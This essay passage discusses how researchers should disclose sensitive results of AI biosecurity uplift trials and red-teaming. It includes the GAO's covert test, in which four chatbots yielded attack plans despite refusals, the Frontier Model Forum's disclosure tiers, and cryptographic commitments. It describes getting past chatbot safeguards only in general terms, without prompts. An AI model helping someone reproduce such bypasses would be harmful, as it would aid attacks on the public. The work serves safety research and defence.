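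*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, also narrows Bostrom's category. It focuses on information that someone could misuse with little or no modification, and that would then pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. This excludes information that is merely embarrassing, but also some information that matters in experiments on attack capability. For example, a convincing script for defrauding pensioners threatens its victims more than it threatens national security. A single detail may also pose no threat alone, yet be the one that someone needs to complete a plan.

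The word "materially" leaves room for judgement, because the same detail helps some people more than others. Lewis and colleagues note that information that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless in those of a terrorist who lacks the equipment or skill to use it. Researchers therefore have to specify which attackers they are worried about before they can judge which details are sensitive.

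### What an experiment produces

| Output | How it could help an attacker | When it is least sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | They identify a goal worth pursuing and may describe what success looks like | The task is a harmless proxy and the instructions give no method |
| Answer key | It separates methods that work from plausible ones that don't | The questions test facts from introductory textbooks |
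| Experts' troubleshooting advice | It supplies practical skill that published methods leave out | The advice covers problems that any basic course teaches |
| Transcripts | They record a sequence of questions, answers and corrections that somebody can follow | The participant failed and nobody marked the reason |
| Successful prompts | Anyone can copy them without understanding why they work | The developer has fixed the weakness |
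| List of steps where AI helped most | It shows where to rely on AI and where to look for a skilled person | It names only broad stages, such as planning |
| Ranking of models by willingness to help | It saves an attacker from testing the models himself | The developers have fixed or withdrawn the worst models |

Answer keys may be more useful to an attacker than they look. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 83% of novices with AI tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice may already have the right answer but be unable to pick it out, and an answer key would let him identify it.

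Reed and colleagues wanted developers to describe in full how testers got the best performance out of a model, but that description would also guide someone who wants to misuse it. The experts that the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish these methods, and many wanted them made public. One compromise is to publish the hours spent and the general approach, such as giving the model tools, but withhold the prompts. Readers can then judge roughly how hard the testers tried, though they can't repeat the test.

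Developers need to know where AI helped most so they can decide which answers to restrict. Researchers can often provide this information by describing the kind of help, without naming a step. Zhang and colleagues report that AI access raised the share of responses showing a major error correction by 37 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 67), yet only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. Developers can learn from this that participants' opinions are a poor guide to what helped them, while attackers learn very little.

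The case against publishing a ranking of models depends on whether anyone can fix them. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to models that readily produce harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. It accepts naming a model that is already public, because outside experts can then help to fix the problem. This works for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but less well for one that people can download, since the developer can't change the copies they already have. The case for publishing is that a determined attacker could try a dozen models himself in a day or two, and a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know which ones are unsafe.

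Researchers can't always judge how sensitive an item is before the experiment, because that often depends on the result. Transcripts from a model that led several novices to success are much more dangerous than transcripts from one that gave bad advice throughout, which would be a poor guide for an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum lists task examples, the names of tested models and the main findings among the items whose treatment may change with the results.

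### Why a collection can be worse than its parts

Suppose a plan has eight steps, the public literature offers five plausible methods for each step, and only one of the five works. There are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible combinations. Every method is public, but an attacker with a document that lists the right one for each step has only one combination to try.

The size of this advantage depends on whether he can test the steps separately. Without the document, he needs at most 40 tries, five for each step, if he can see at once whether a step worked. If he learns only at the end whether the whole plan worked, he may need hundreds of thousands. Collections are therefore most sensitive when early mistakes are hard to notice.

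Lewis and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece might be a practical skill or a widely useful innovation rather than an experimental result. The comparison also implies that a piece can become more sensitive after publication, as other people add the missing ones. Two research teams could each withhold a different half of a method and so publish all of it between them, which a reviewer who reads one paper at a time would miss.

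Benchmarks and scoring guides are collections of this kind. Specialists choose the questions, discard trivial ones and check the answers, so the selection is new even though most of the individual facts may be public.

### "It is already on the internet"

People often defend publication by pointing out that the information is already available. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The information is already public.
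2. The people who might misuse it would find it without the new publication.
3. They would recognise it as correct and important.
4. They could use it as easily in its existing form as in the new one.

If all four are true, publishing the information makes no harmful act easier. The first is the easiest to check, but it does not establish the other three.

For scattered facts, the first premise is true and the others are doubtful. An uplift trial with an internet-only control arm provides some evidence about the doubtful ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did far better on the virology questions than novices with only web search. Either many of the answers were not online, or novices could not find and recognise them in 90 minutes. Either way, the AI gave novices something that the internet alone had not. A team that finds a large uplift like this can hardly argue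 that publishing its AI arm's transcripts would add nothing to what is online. A team that finds no uplift can argue this more credibly, if its trial was large enough to detect one.

Tacit skill is practical know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Lewis and colleagues think it may be an important barrier to misuse, because scientific papers seldom convey it. If so, publishing a bare method is less dangerous than it seems, but publishing an expert's troubleshooting advice may put some of that skill into writing for the first time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that AI can make tacit knowledge easier to pass on, although the pilot was too small to measure this. If that is right, the barrier is getting weaker, and a method that was safe to publish ten years ago may not be safe now.

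According to Atanda and colleagues, al-Qaeda's deputy leader started the group's biological programme after studying Western biomedical publications, and the group set up a rudimentary laboratory guided entirely by open literature. Public papers evidently helped the group to begin, but the large-scale attack it planned never took place. This doesn't prove that the group lacked the necessary skill, since such a programme can fail for many other reasons.

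An expert's confirmation that a plan would work is the hardest case for the argument, because it adds no new method. The attacker may already have the plan but lack a reason to choose it over the others, so the third premise fails. Suppose he has ten plans that look equally good, only one works, and each takes three months to try. On average he needs 5.5 tries, or 16.5 months, to succeed. If an expert tells him which plan is right, he needs three months. Being told that one particular plan is wrong saves him only about six weeks on average.

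Human trials can produce many such confirmations. In Amazon's study, for example, experts scored about 700 attack plans written by novices. Most of these plans may be useless to an attacker, but with a list of the highest-scoring ones he would know where to start.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search engines, uses the public-availability argument more carefully. It argues that companies already sell the know-how, so measuring manipulation will help defenders more than manipulators. The researchers still withhold the templates they used to generate content. These positions are consistent because a free template would spare manipulators the cost of buying a method, while a measurement of how well manipulation works would not.

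The argument does hold for a single fact found in any textbook. It is also stronger when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably already know the information or could rediscover it. Lewis and colleagues warn that when attackers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even something easy to rediscover can be risky, because many of them would never have found it on their own.

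### What proxy tasks cost

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by testing a harmless proxy task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of making pharmaceuticals and growing low-risk bacteria. It adds that studying AI help with real weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Proxies also make results safer to publish, as the harmless virus did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

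The cost is a weaker inference to the dangerous task. Suppose that 10% of people complete a proxy without AI and 30% complete it with AI, a threefold gain. The dangerous task requires the same skills plus one more step, which 5% of people can do without AI. If success on this step is independent of success on the rest, 0.5% of people would complete the dangerous task without AI. The figure with AI depends on something that the proxy never tested:

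- If AI doesn't help with the extra step, 1.5% succeed, which is still a threefold gain.
- If AI raises success on the extra step to 20%, 6% succeed, a twelvefold gain.

The proxy result fits both possibilities, and they could lead to quite different decisions about releasing a model.

Checking proxies against other harmless tasks reduces this uncertainty, but perhaps not by much. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a proxy should predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in one result that another result accounts for. At 0.25, three-quarters of the variation is unexplained, and the typical prediction error is only about 13% smaller than it would be without the proxy (√0.75 ≈ 0.87).

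A proxy that more closely resembles the dangerous procedure gives a better prediction but is also more sensitive. If the harmless procedure is nearly identical to the dangerous one, its instructions, transcripts and troubleshooting advice will also work for most of the dangerous one. Changing the name of an organism or target in these materials does little to prevent their misuse.

Explaining which dangerous task a harmless proxy stands for can be sensitive even when the proxy is not. To check whether the results apply to the dangerous task, a reader has to know which dangerous step each harmless step represents, and an attacker could use that information as an outline. The Frontier Model Forum would share detailed interpretations of proxy tests only with trusted experts. The public may then see a complete account of the harmless experiment but have to trust that it is relevant to the dangerous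 task.

### Three invented cases

Imagine a trial of a dangerous activity with five steps. The researchers are considering three things they could publish.

Researchers could report only a success rate, for example that 2% of participants completed the task without AI and 8% with it. This contains no method, so it is not a sensitive technique. It does create a small attention hazard, because attackers can learn from it that AI is worth trying. The hazard would be larger if few people had thought of the activity before, in which case the researchers might describe the activity in more general terms. In most cases the figure should be public, since nobody can judge the risk without it.

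**A success rate for each step.** The next option is to show how many of the people who reached each step completed it:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 65% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% |

Multiplying each column gives the overall rates of 2% and 8%. The table also shows that AI solves most of the problem at step 3 but doesn't help with step 5. An attacker who knew this might recruit a specialist for step 5. If the specialist succeeded 90% of the time, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 8% to 24%.

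The table's sensitivity depends on its labels. An attacker can't act on the table here because its steps are only numbered. If it gave the exact name of each step in a real attack, it could triple an attacker's chance of success and would meet the definition. Labels such as "planning" and "practical work" fall in between, and someone who knows the field should check whether an attacker could work out the exact steps from them.

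Finally, the researchers could publish an **annotated transcript** of one successful participant's conversation with the model, with a specialist's notes on which answers were right, which were wrong and how to correct them. This clearly meets the definition, even if every sentence in it is available elsewhere. The conversation puts the steps in order, the notes correct the errors, and the participant's success confirms that the result works. Deleting the most alarming words would not help much, because a reader could still follow the corrections. If outsiders need to see how the model helped, the researchers could write an example about a harmless subject, although it could not be used to check the scores.

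## Whether and how to publish

Once researchers know which details of an experiment are sensitive, they must decide what to publish, when, and who may see the rest. They can use tiered disclosure, which gives readers different amounts of detail according to their need and trustworthiness. They can also hold a finding back until someone has fixed the weakness it describes.

### Reasons to publish

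The simplest reason to publish is to warn people. If novices with AI can now do something that used to take a specialist, police forces, laboratory suppliers and other AI developers need to hear about it to prepare. Warning them privately works well when the defenders are few and easy to identify, but it doesn't work for fraud, because anyone with a bank account needs the warning.

Publication also exposes mistakes. Readers can work out that the 4.16 in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio because the paper gives the success rates. A few vetted reviewers could have done the same calculation in private, and they may be the only option for sensitive material. But whoever picks the reviewers also limits the criticism. Gary Marcus could reanalyse OpenAI's GPT-4 study only because the company had published the scores, and OpenAI might not have chosen him as a reviewer.

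Replicating an experiment requires more detail than criticizing it, because a second team needs the tasks, the instructions and the scoring rules. But every repeat of a dangerous experiment creates another set of transcripts and answer keys, held by people the original team may not know. For the most sensitive experiments, letting a second team repeat the work under the same controls makes more sense than publishing the full protocol.

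Defenders can also use the published details. A developer that learns which requests got past its safeguards can try to block them. Attackers can read the same details, so the effect of publishing depends on who acts faster and whether a fix exists. A software company can sometimes send customers a fix for a flaw within days, but nobody can immunize a population against a new virus that quickly.

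### Reasons to withhold

The main reason to withhold a finding is that it may help an attacker. The best counterargument is that capable attackers will eventually find the same thing, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. This is often true in the long run. Delaying publication can still help, but it has little value unless somebody uses the time to build a defence.

The risk of drawing attackers' attention is a weaker reason to withhold results than it was a few years ago. Newspapers now regularly report that chatbots have helped to plan attacks, so attackers learn little about where to look from one more success rate. The reason is as strong as before for kinds of attack that few people have considered.

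Publication is also irreversible, whereas a team that withholds a finding can still publish it later. Suppose, for illustration, that a detail has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous, in which case publishing it does 100 units of harm. Publishing now brings 15 units of benefit, so the expected net benefit is 5. In six months the benefit will have shrunk to 12, but the team will know whether the detail is dangerous. Waiting, and publishing only if the detail is not dangerous, raises the expected net benefit to 10.8.

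- Publish now: 15 − 0.10 × 100 = 5
- Wait, and publish only if it is safe: 0.90 × 12 = 10.8

Publishing now does more good than harm on average, but waiting is about twice as good. If the chance of danger were below about 3.4%, publishing now would be better. One objection to waiting is that it also causes irreversible harm, since people whom a warning would have protected may lose their savings or their lives in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that the team will learn something in six months and return to the question, but a temporary delay easily becomes permanent unless the team sets a date to review it.

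When several teams make the same dangerous discovery, the chance that at least one will wrongly judge it safe to publish rises with the number of teams, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five teams each hold a detail that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A team that is less worried than its peers therefore has a reason to consult them before publishing. But if every team has a veto, the most nervous one decides for all of them, which can keep safe details from being published.

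### When a developer invokes security

A developer's test of its own model may produce results that would delay a release or frighten customers. If the developer then says it can't publish them for security reasons, outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the withheld results. The claim may well be true, since the developer probably knows more than anyone about how people misuse its model. But a company that only wanted to protect its reputation could give the same explanation.

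Security seldom justifies hiding an overall success rate, the number of participants or the fact that a test took place, and a developer that hides these should give readers a more specific reason. A developer that withholds material can also let an independent body vouch for the full version, as STREAM allows, or have outside specialists re-score the withheld answers. These checks protect readers only if the outsiders can publish an unfavourable verdict without the developer's permission.

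Developers should also set their rules for withholding details before they see the results, because selective withholding lets readers infer what was found. Suppose 20% of tests produce alarming results, and a developer withholds the details of 90% of those but only 10% of the reassuring ones. When details are withheld, the result is then alarming 69% of the time (0.18 ÷ 0.26), which attackers can infer as easily as journalists can. If the developer withholds the same kinds of detail whatever the result, readers can't infer the result from what is missing.

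Governments have similar conflicts. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran with about 40 researchers in October 2024. They found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, but the institute never published the report. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said that publishing similar studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. The institute declined to comment, so this explanation rests on unnamed sources. If they are right, findings useful to defenders stayed private for reasons unrelated to security.

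### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a way to sort the results of biological safety tests (benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials). Its default is to share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, full methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations |
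| 2 | Trusted networks | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, how the testers enhanced the model\* |
| 3 | Those who need the information to act | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private test sets |

A threat model describes who might attack, how, and with what resources. Trusted networks can include government agencies, vetted researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. Governments may receive material in Tier 2, and in Tier 3 "when appropriate", but have no tier of their own.

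A team using the scheme first sorts each item by type, then checks the items marked with an asterisk, whose tier may change depending on the result. For example, a main finding is normally public, but not if it confirms a specific new biological threat. The seriousness of the threat also matters, and full threat models for the worst cases should stay mostly private, even within trusted networks. Some material can be shared more widely later. The Forum suggests that a team may do this with a model's weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

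Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders have good reason to check this claim because it suits the developer, and if it is true, the evidence is less likely to help an attacker. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable protection against misuse, but it gives the public the least evidence about the most worrying models. Readers told only that the risk is "high" can't judge whether it should have been rated "critical".

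The scheme has two other weaknesses. First, it recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, although readers need many of those details to tell whether a comparison was matched. Hong and colleagues published the statistical plan and analysis code for their laboratory trial, which the Forum helped to fund, and neither obviously helped an attacker. Second, Tier 3 includes the model's developer among those who may be told about a specific weakness, so a company that finds a flaw in its own model could follow the guidance without telling anyone outside. The Forum calls the tiers preliminary, and they reflect the thinking of the companies whose results they would cover.

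### Sorting an invented result

Suppose an independent team tests a chatbot that has been on sale for two months. The team gives 120 novices a harmless laboratory task, 60 with the chatbot and 60 with only the internet. Eighteen people in the chatbot group finish, compared with six in the internet-only group. Most of the gain comes from one troubleshooting step. While preparing the trial, the team also found a weakness that makes the chatbot answer most requests it should refuse.

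| Item | Who sees it at first | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 30% finished with AI and 10% without, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 34) | The public | A finding that pointed to a specific new threat |
| Participants' backgrounds, general design and limitations | The public | Very little |
| One example task | The public, with hazardous details removed | A task that can't be made harmless by editing |
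| The step where AI helped, and the dangerous step it stands for | Trusted networks | A broader description might be safe to publish |
| Detailed protocol and the methods used to get the best from the model | Trusted networks | The team could publish the hours spent |
| The weakness in the safeguards | The developer, and a government agency if it needs to act | A fix, or the end of a set period |
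| The team's private question set | The developer, evaluators or security officials who need it | Another evaluator may need it to repeat the test |

It is harder to decide whether to publish the chatbot's name, because two conflicting pieces of the Forum's advice apply to it. The Forum accepts naming a model that is already public, but advises against naming one with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

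The team could publish the uplift result with the chatbot's name but withhold the weakness until the developer has fixed it. That works if people can get the same uplift through ordinary use. If the novices succeeded only because of the weakness, naming the chatbot would tell attackers which one to probe, so the team should leave the name out for now. In either case, the team should give the developer a deadline, because a developer that expects silence for as long as the flaw remains has less reason to hurry. The Forum's 12 months is only an example of when wider sharing might become acceptable.

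### The GAO's test of four chatbots

In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, had to decide whether and how to publish a real result. Its investigators had covertly asked four chatbots for help with terrorist attacks, and all four had provided it. The report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, is dated 16 October and came out on 18 November, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who was about to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, had requested it.

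The investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose four popular American platforms: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving a mass-casualty explosion and two to an attack on the electricity grid that would cause economic harm. They tested the consumer versions available in spring 2026, without telling the developers. Each platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators still got usable information from each one in less than 12 hours of testing.

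The investigators then asked specialists whether the information was correct. Kevin Walsh, a director at the GAO, told Cybernews that a bomb-squad commander had confirmed that the explosive would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). Walsh also said in an interview that experts thought the attack on the grid would have an effect (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). The GAO called the plans "largely viable", but its own research and site visits found errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists a wrong date, inaccurate maps and physical barriers that the chatbots had overlooked. For safety, the investigators changed some of their checks and did not test every instruction. They judged whether the information could help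 someone plan an attack, and did not claim that an attack would succeed.

The published report labels the platforms A to D and never reveals which produced which plan. It also omits the prompts and the instructions for carrying out the attacks. The GAO feared that such details would help others repeat the tests. Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the research at all, but that keeping quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

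Leaving out the platforms' names deprived readers of less than it seems, because each platform had only one test and platforms in different scenarios had different tasks. A table of names would have invited a ranking that the data could not support. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms. The omissions were a bigger problem for the companies. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic, in its reply, thanked the GAO for its care with sensitive material but asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

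The report contained enough detail about the plans that news stories could describe several of them. Publishers can't control which details reporters will repeat, so when deciding whether to include a detail, they have to assume it will appear on its own in a headline.

### What the GAO's test could not measure

In CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), the GAO says that the details "were not novel" and many were available online, but that plans that "could have taken weeks or months" were finished in hours. The hours come from the test, but it had no control arm, so nobody measured how long the plans would have taken without AI.

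The GAO's results would be the same whether comparable investigators with only a search engine would have needed 15 hours or 300. In the first case AI would have saved very little time, and in the second it would have made the work at least 25 times as fast. Anthropic objected that without such a baseline the test did not measure uplift. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but replied that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

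It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from the rest. A control arm would largely have solved this problem, because both groups would have had the same outside sources and similar experience. Specialists could then have judged the plans without knowing which group had written them. However, the investigators would have had a second set of attack plans to keep secret.

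The GAO's own conclusion about the safeguards doesn't require a control arm. Four widely used products gave persistent testers information that the products' makers had tried to block. One success on each is enough to prove that this can happen, but not to estimate how often. If a tester's true chance of success were 50%, four independent tests would all succeed about 6% of the time.

The companies said they had since improved their products. OpenAI tested its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Replaying old requests is also an easier test for a model to pass than the original, in which the investigators could change their approach after each refusal. A fair check would give new testers the same 12 hours with the new model.

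### Bird flu and designed proteins

Biologists had argued over the same choice more than a decade earlier. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Wild H5N1 seldom passed from person to person, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

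In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Health officials and some flu researchers would still have needed those details, for instance to look for the same changes in wild viruses. But no system existed for sharing them with only those people, and laws on exports and freedom of information made it hard to create one quickly. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay.

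The board reconsidered revised versions of the papers in March. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been arranged in a way that favoured publication. The US National Institutes of Health, which ran the board's meetings, had also funded both studies. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

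No attack based on either paper is publicly known. This is weak evidence that publishing them was right, because such attacks would probably be rare even if the papers had made them easier.

The second case is a 2025 paper in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers used AI to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers, and found that screening tools missed many of them. They reported this to the tools' developers and government officials before publishing. After updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers thought most likely to work.

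The paper is public, but the riskier data and code are not. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds them and decides who gets access. Applicants have to say who they are and why they need the material, and the more hazardous parts have stricter conditions. Microsoft funded the arrangement for the long term, and the terms allow the non-profit to release material that is no longer dangerous.

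| | H5N1 papers | Designed proteins |
|---|---|---|
| When people arranged controlled access | They tried after the papers were written, and failed | Before publication |
| Who could reduce the danger | Health agencies, by watching for similar viruses | A small group of screening-tool developers, with software updates |
| Who decided on access to the details | Nobody, because the journals published them | An independent non-profit |
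| What the public finally got | Everything | The findings, without the riskier data and code |

The protein researchers had an easier problem because the weakness was in software, and a few developers could fix much of it before anyone announced it. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, months before the board's recommendation, and there was no comparable fix to protect people from the virus. Experiments with AI fall between these cases. A developer can update a chatbot on its own servers, but it can't change downloaded copies or erase what a novice has already learned.

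Managed access has drawbacks. Somebody has to judge applications for years, and an unknown researcher at a small university may find it harder to get approval than a well-known one at a rich institution. The non-profit can refuse a critic, and an approved applicant can carelessly leak the data. But managed access would have given the virologists a middle option they lacked in 2012, between publishing the details and withholding them from nearly everyone.

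### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The protein researchers borrowed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which computer-security specialists have used for decades. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it. The two sides confirm the problem, agree on a timetable and publish after the repair. The deadline matters because a company that could delay publication indefinitely might never fix the flaw.

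Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw after reporting it. If the company does so, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the team publishes them when the 90 days end. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. People then know that a problem exists, but not how to exploit it.

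A weakness in a chatbot's safeguards is harder to fix than most software flaws. The developer can block the exact request that a tester used and still leave similar ones open, so the tester should check the repair with new attempts. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, in which case the tester has to tell several competitors at once. A short publication deadline could expose users before any of the companies has a reliable fix, but a year is a long time when developers replace their models every few months. The tester might reasonably set a deadline of 90 days and extend it for a company that shows real progress.

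The GAO followed only part of this routine. The companies saw enough of its findings to send written replies before publication, and OpenAI was able to rerun requests from the tests. But Anthropic was still asking for details in October, months after the testing. The GAO could have privately given each company its own results and prompts without making its public report any more dangerous.

Uplift findings often reveal no single flaw that a developer could fix. If a trial shows that a model simply teaches laboratory skills well, the developer can restrict some answers, but it can't remove the capability without also making the model worse for students. A disclosure deadline is less useful in such cases, and the team has to decide instead how much detail each group of readers needs.

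### Proving that a withheld finding existed

A developer that withholds a result could secretly change it before showing it to anyone. A cryptographic hash makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common hash function. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make two different files with the same string.

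To use it, the developer:

1. writes the full report and adds a long random number to it
2. calculates the hash of the whole file and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date that the developer can't alter
3. keeps the file and the random number secret
4. later gives the file to an auditor, or to the public, who calculates the hash again and checks that the two match.

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the results. In the invented trial, each arm of 60 people could have had from 0 to 60 successes, so there are 61 × 61 = 3,721 possible results. If the file contained only the two success counts in a standard sentence, anyone could quickly hash all 3,721 versions and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number multiplies the possibilities by about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to try.

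Hashing each part of the report separately also helps. The team can then publish the scores, give vetted researchers the protocol and keep the transcripts private, while each reader checks the part they received against its original hash. Two regulators can compare hashes to confirm that they received the same document.

A matching hash proves that somebody had this exact file by a certain date. It does not prove that the contents are true or that the experiment took place, and it does not force the developer to release the file. A dishonest developer could hash ten reports with ten different conclusions and reveal only the convenient one. A public register with one numbered entry for each planned test would prevent that, particularly if an outside body kept a copy of every file. Hashes therefore work best as an addition to pre-registration, since they protect a record that somebody has already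 promised to make.

### What the law says about redaction

California and the European Union both let developers remove sensitive material from the safety documents they publish. California's rules come from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the act, lists greater transparency among its aims. The largest developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, they may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The act also allows redactions to protect public safety or comply with other laws.

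A developer that redacts something must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. These duties make a silent omission harder to defend. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. But "trade secrets" is a broad ground for redaction, and no outside reader routinely receives the full version under the act to judge whether a redaction was necessary. The act also defines catastrophic risk by very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, so a study of ordinary fraud would usually fall outside the definition.

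Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree, under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to publish summaries of their safety framework and of their report on each model where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a model report must still describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Signing is voluntary and is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

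The code has a stronger check on the conflict of interest than the Californian act. The EU's AI Office receives the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so an official can compare the full findings with the public summary. The public sees less, because the code requires only a summary, with no note explaining each removal. A developer could go beyond both sets of rules by sending the regulator the full report and marking each omission in the public version with the reason for it.

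## Duties to participants, targets and outsiders

These experiments can hurt three groups of people in ways that redacting the results afterward can't prevent. *Participants* perform the tasks, like the novices in a laboratory trial. *Targets* are people researchers try an attack on, for example by sending them a fake email. *Outsiders* have no part in the experiment but can be harmed if it goes wrong, for instance if a test agent breaks into their company's network. Participants can agree to the risks beforehand and targets can agree to some of them, but outsiders can't agree to any.

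### What an ethics board reviews

Universities generally require an ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, to approve research on people before it starts. American boards work from the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in the 1970s after the public learned that government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in order to study them. It has three principles:

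- **Respect for persons:** people decide for themselves whether to take part, with enough information to do so, and those less able to decide get extra protection.
- **Beneficence:** researchers keep the harm as small and the benefit as large as they can.
- **Justice:** one group should not bear the risks of research that mainly benefits another.

A board applies these by reading the consent form, the recruitment notice and the plans for payment and privacy, and by asking whether the likely benefit justifies the risk.

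The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the principles to research on computers and networks. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which covers obeying the law and being open and accountable about methods. It also says researchers should identify everyone their work could affect, including people they never deal with, because an experiment on a network can reach thousands of people through their machines. It says researchers should also plan for harm that happens despite their precautions.

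The Menlo Report is only guidance, and the rules that bind American boards are narrower. The Common Rule, a federal regulation, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, or obtains identifiable private information. Under the rule, boards should also not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research, so a board that follows it will not weigh whether a published attack method could help criminals. The rule mainly covers research that the federal government funds or conducts, so a company that tests its own model with its own money may not need a board's approval.

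Ethics review can miss people whom a study affects. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, to see whether its maintainers would catch them. The university's review board decided that this was not research on human subjects, even though the researchers had deceived the maintainers and used their time. In 2021 the maintainers found out and barred the university from contributing.

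### Consent and screening for participants

A harmless proxy task removes most of the physical danger to participants, but it makes informed consent harder to get. If the team keeps secret which dangerous task the proxy stands for, it can't tell participants exactly what their work is for. It can still tell them that the study measures how much AI could help an attacker, which is probably what most people would want to know before agreeing. Participants also need to know who will read their conversations with the model and whether they may talk about the study afterwards.

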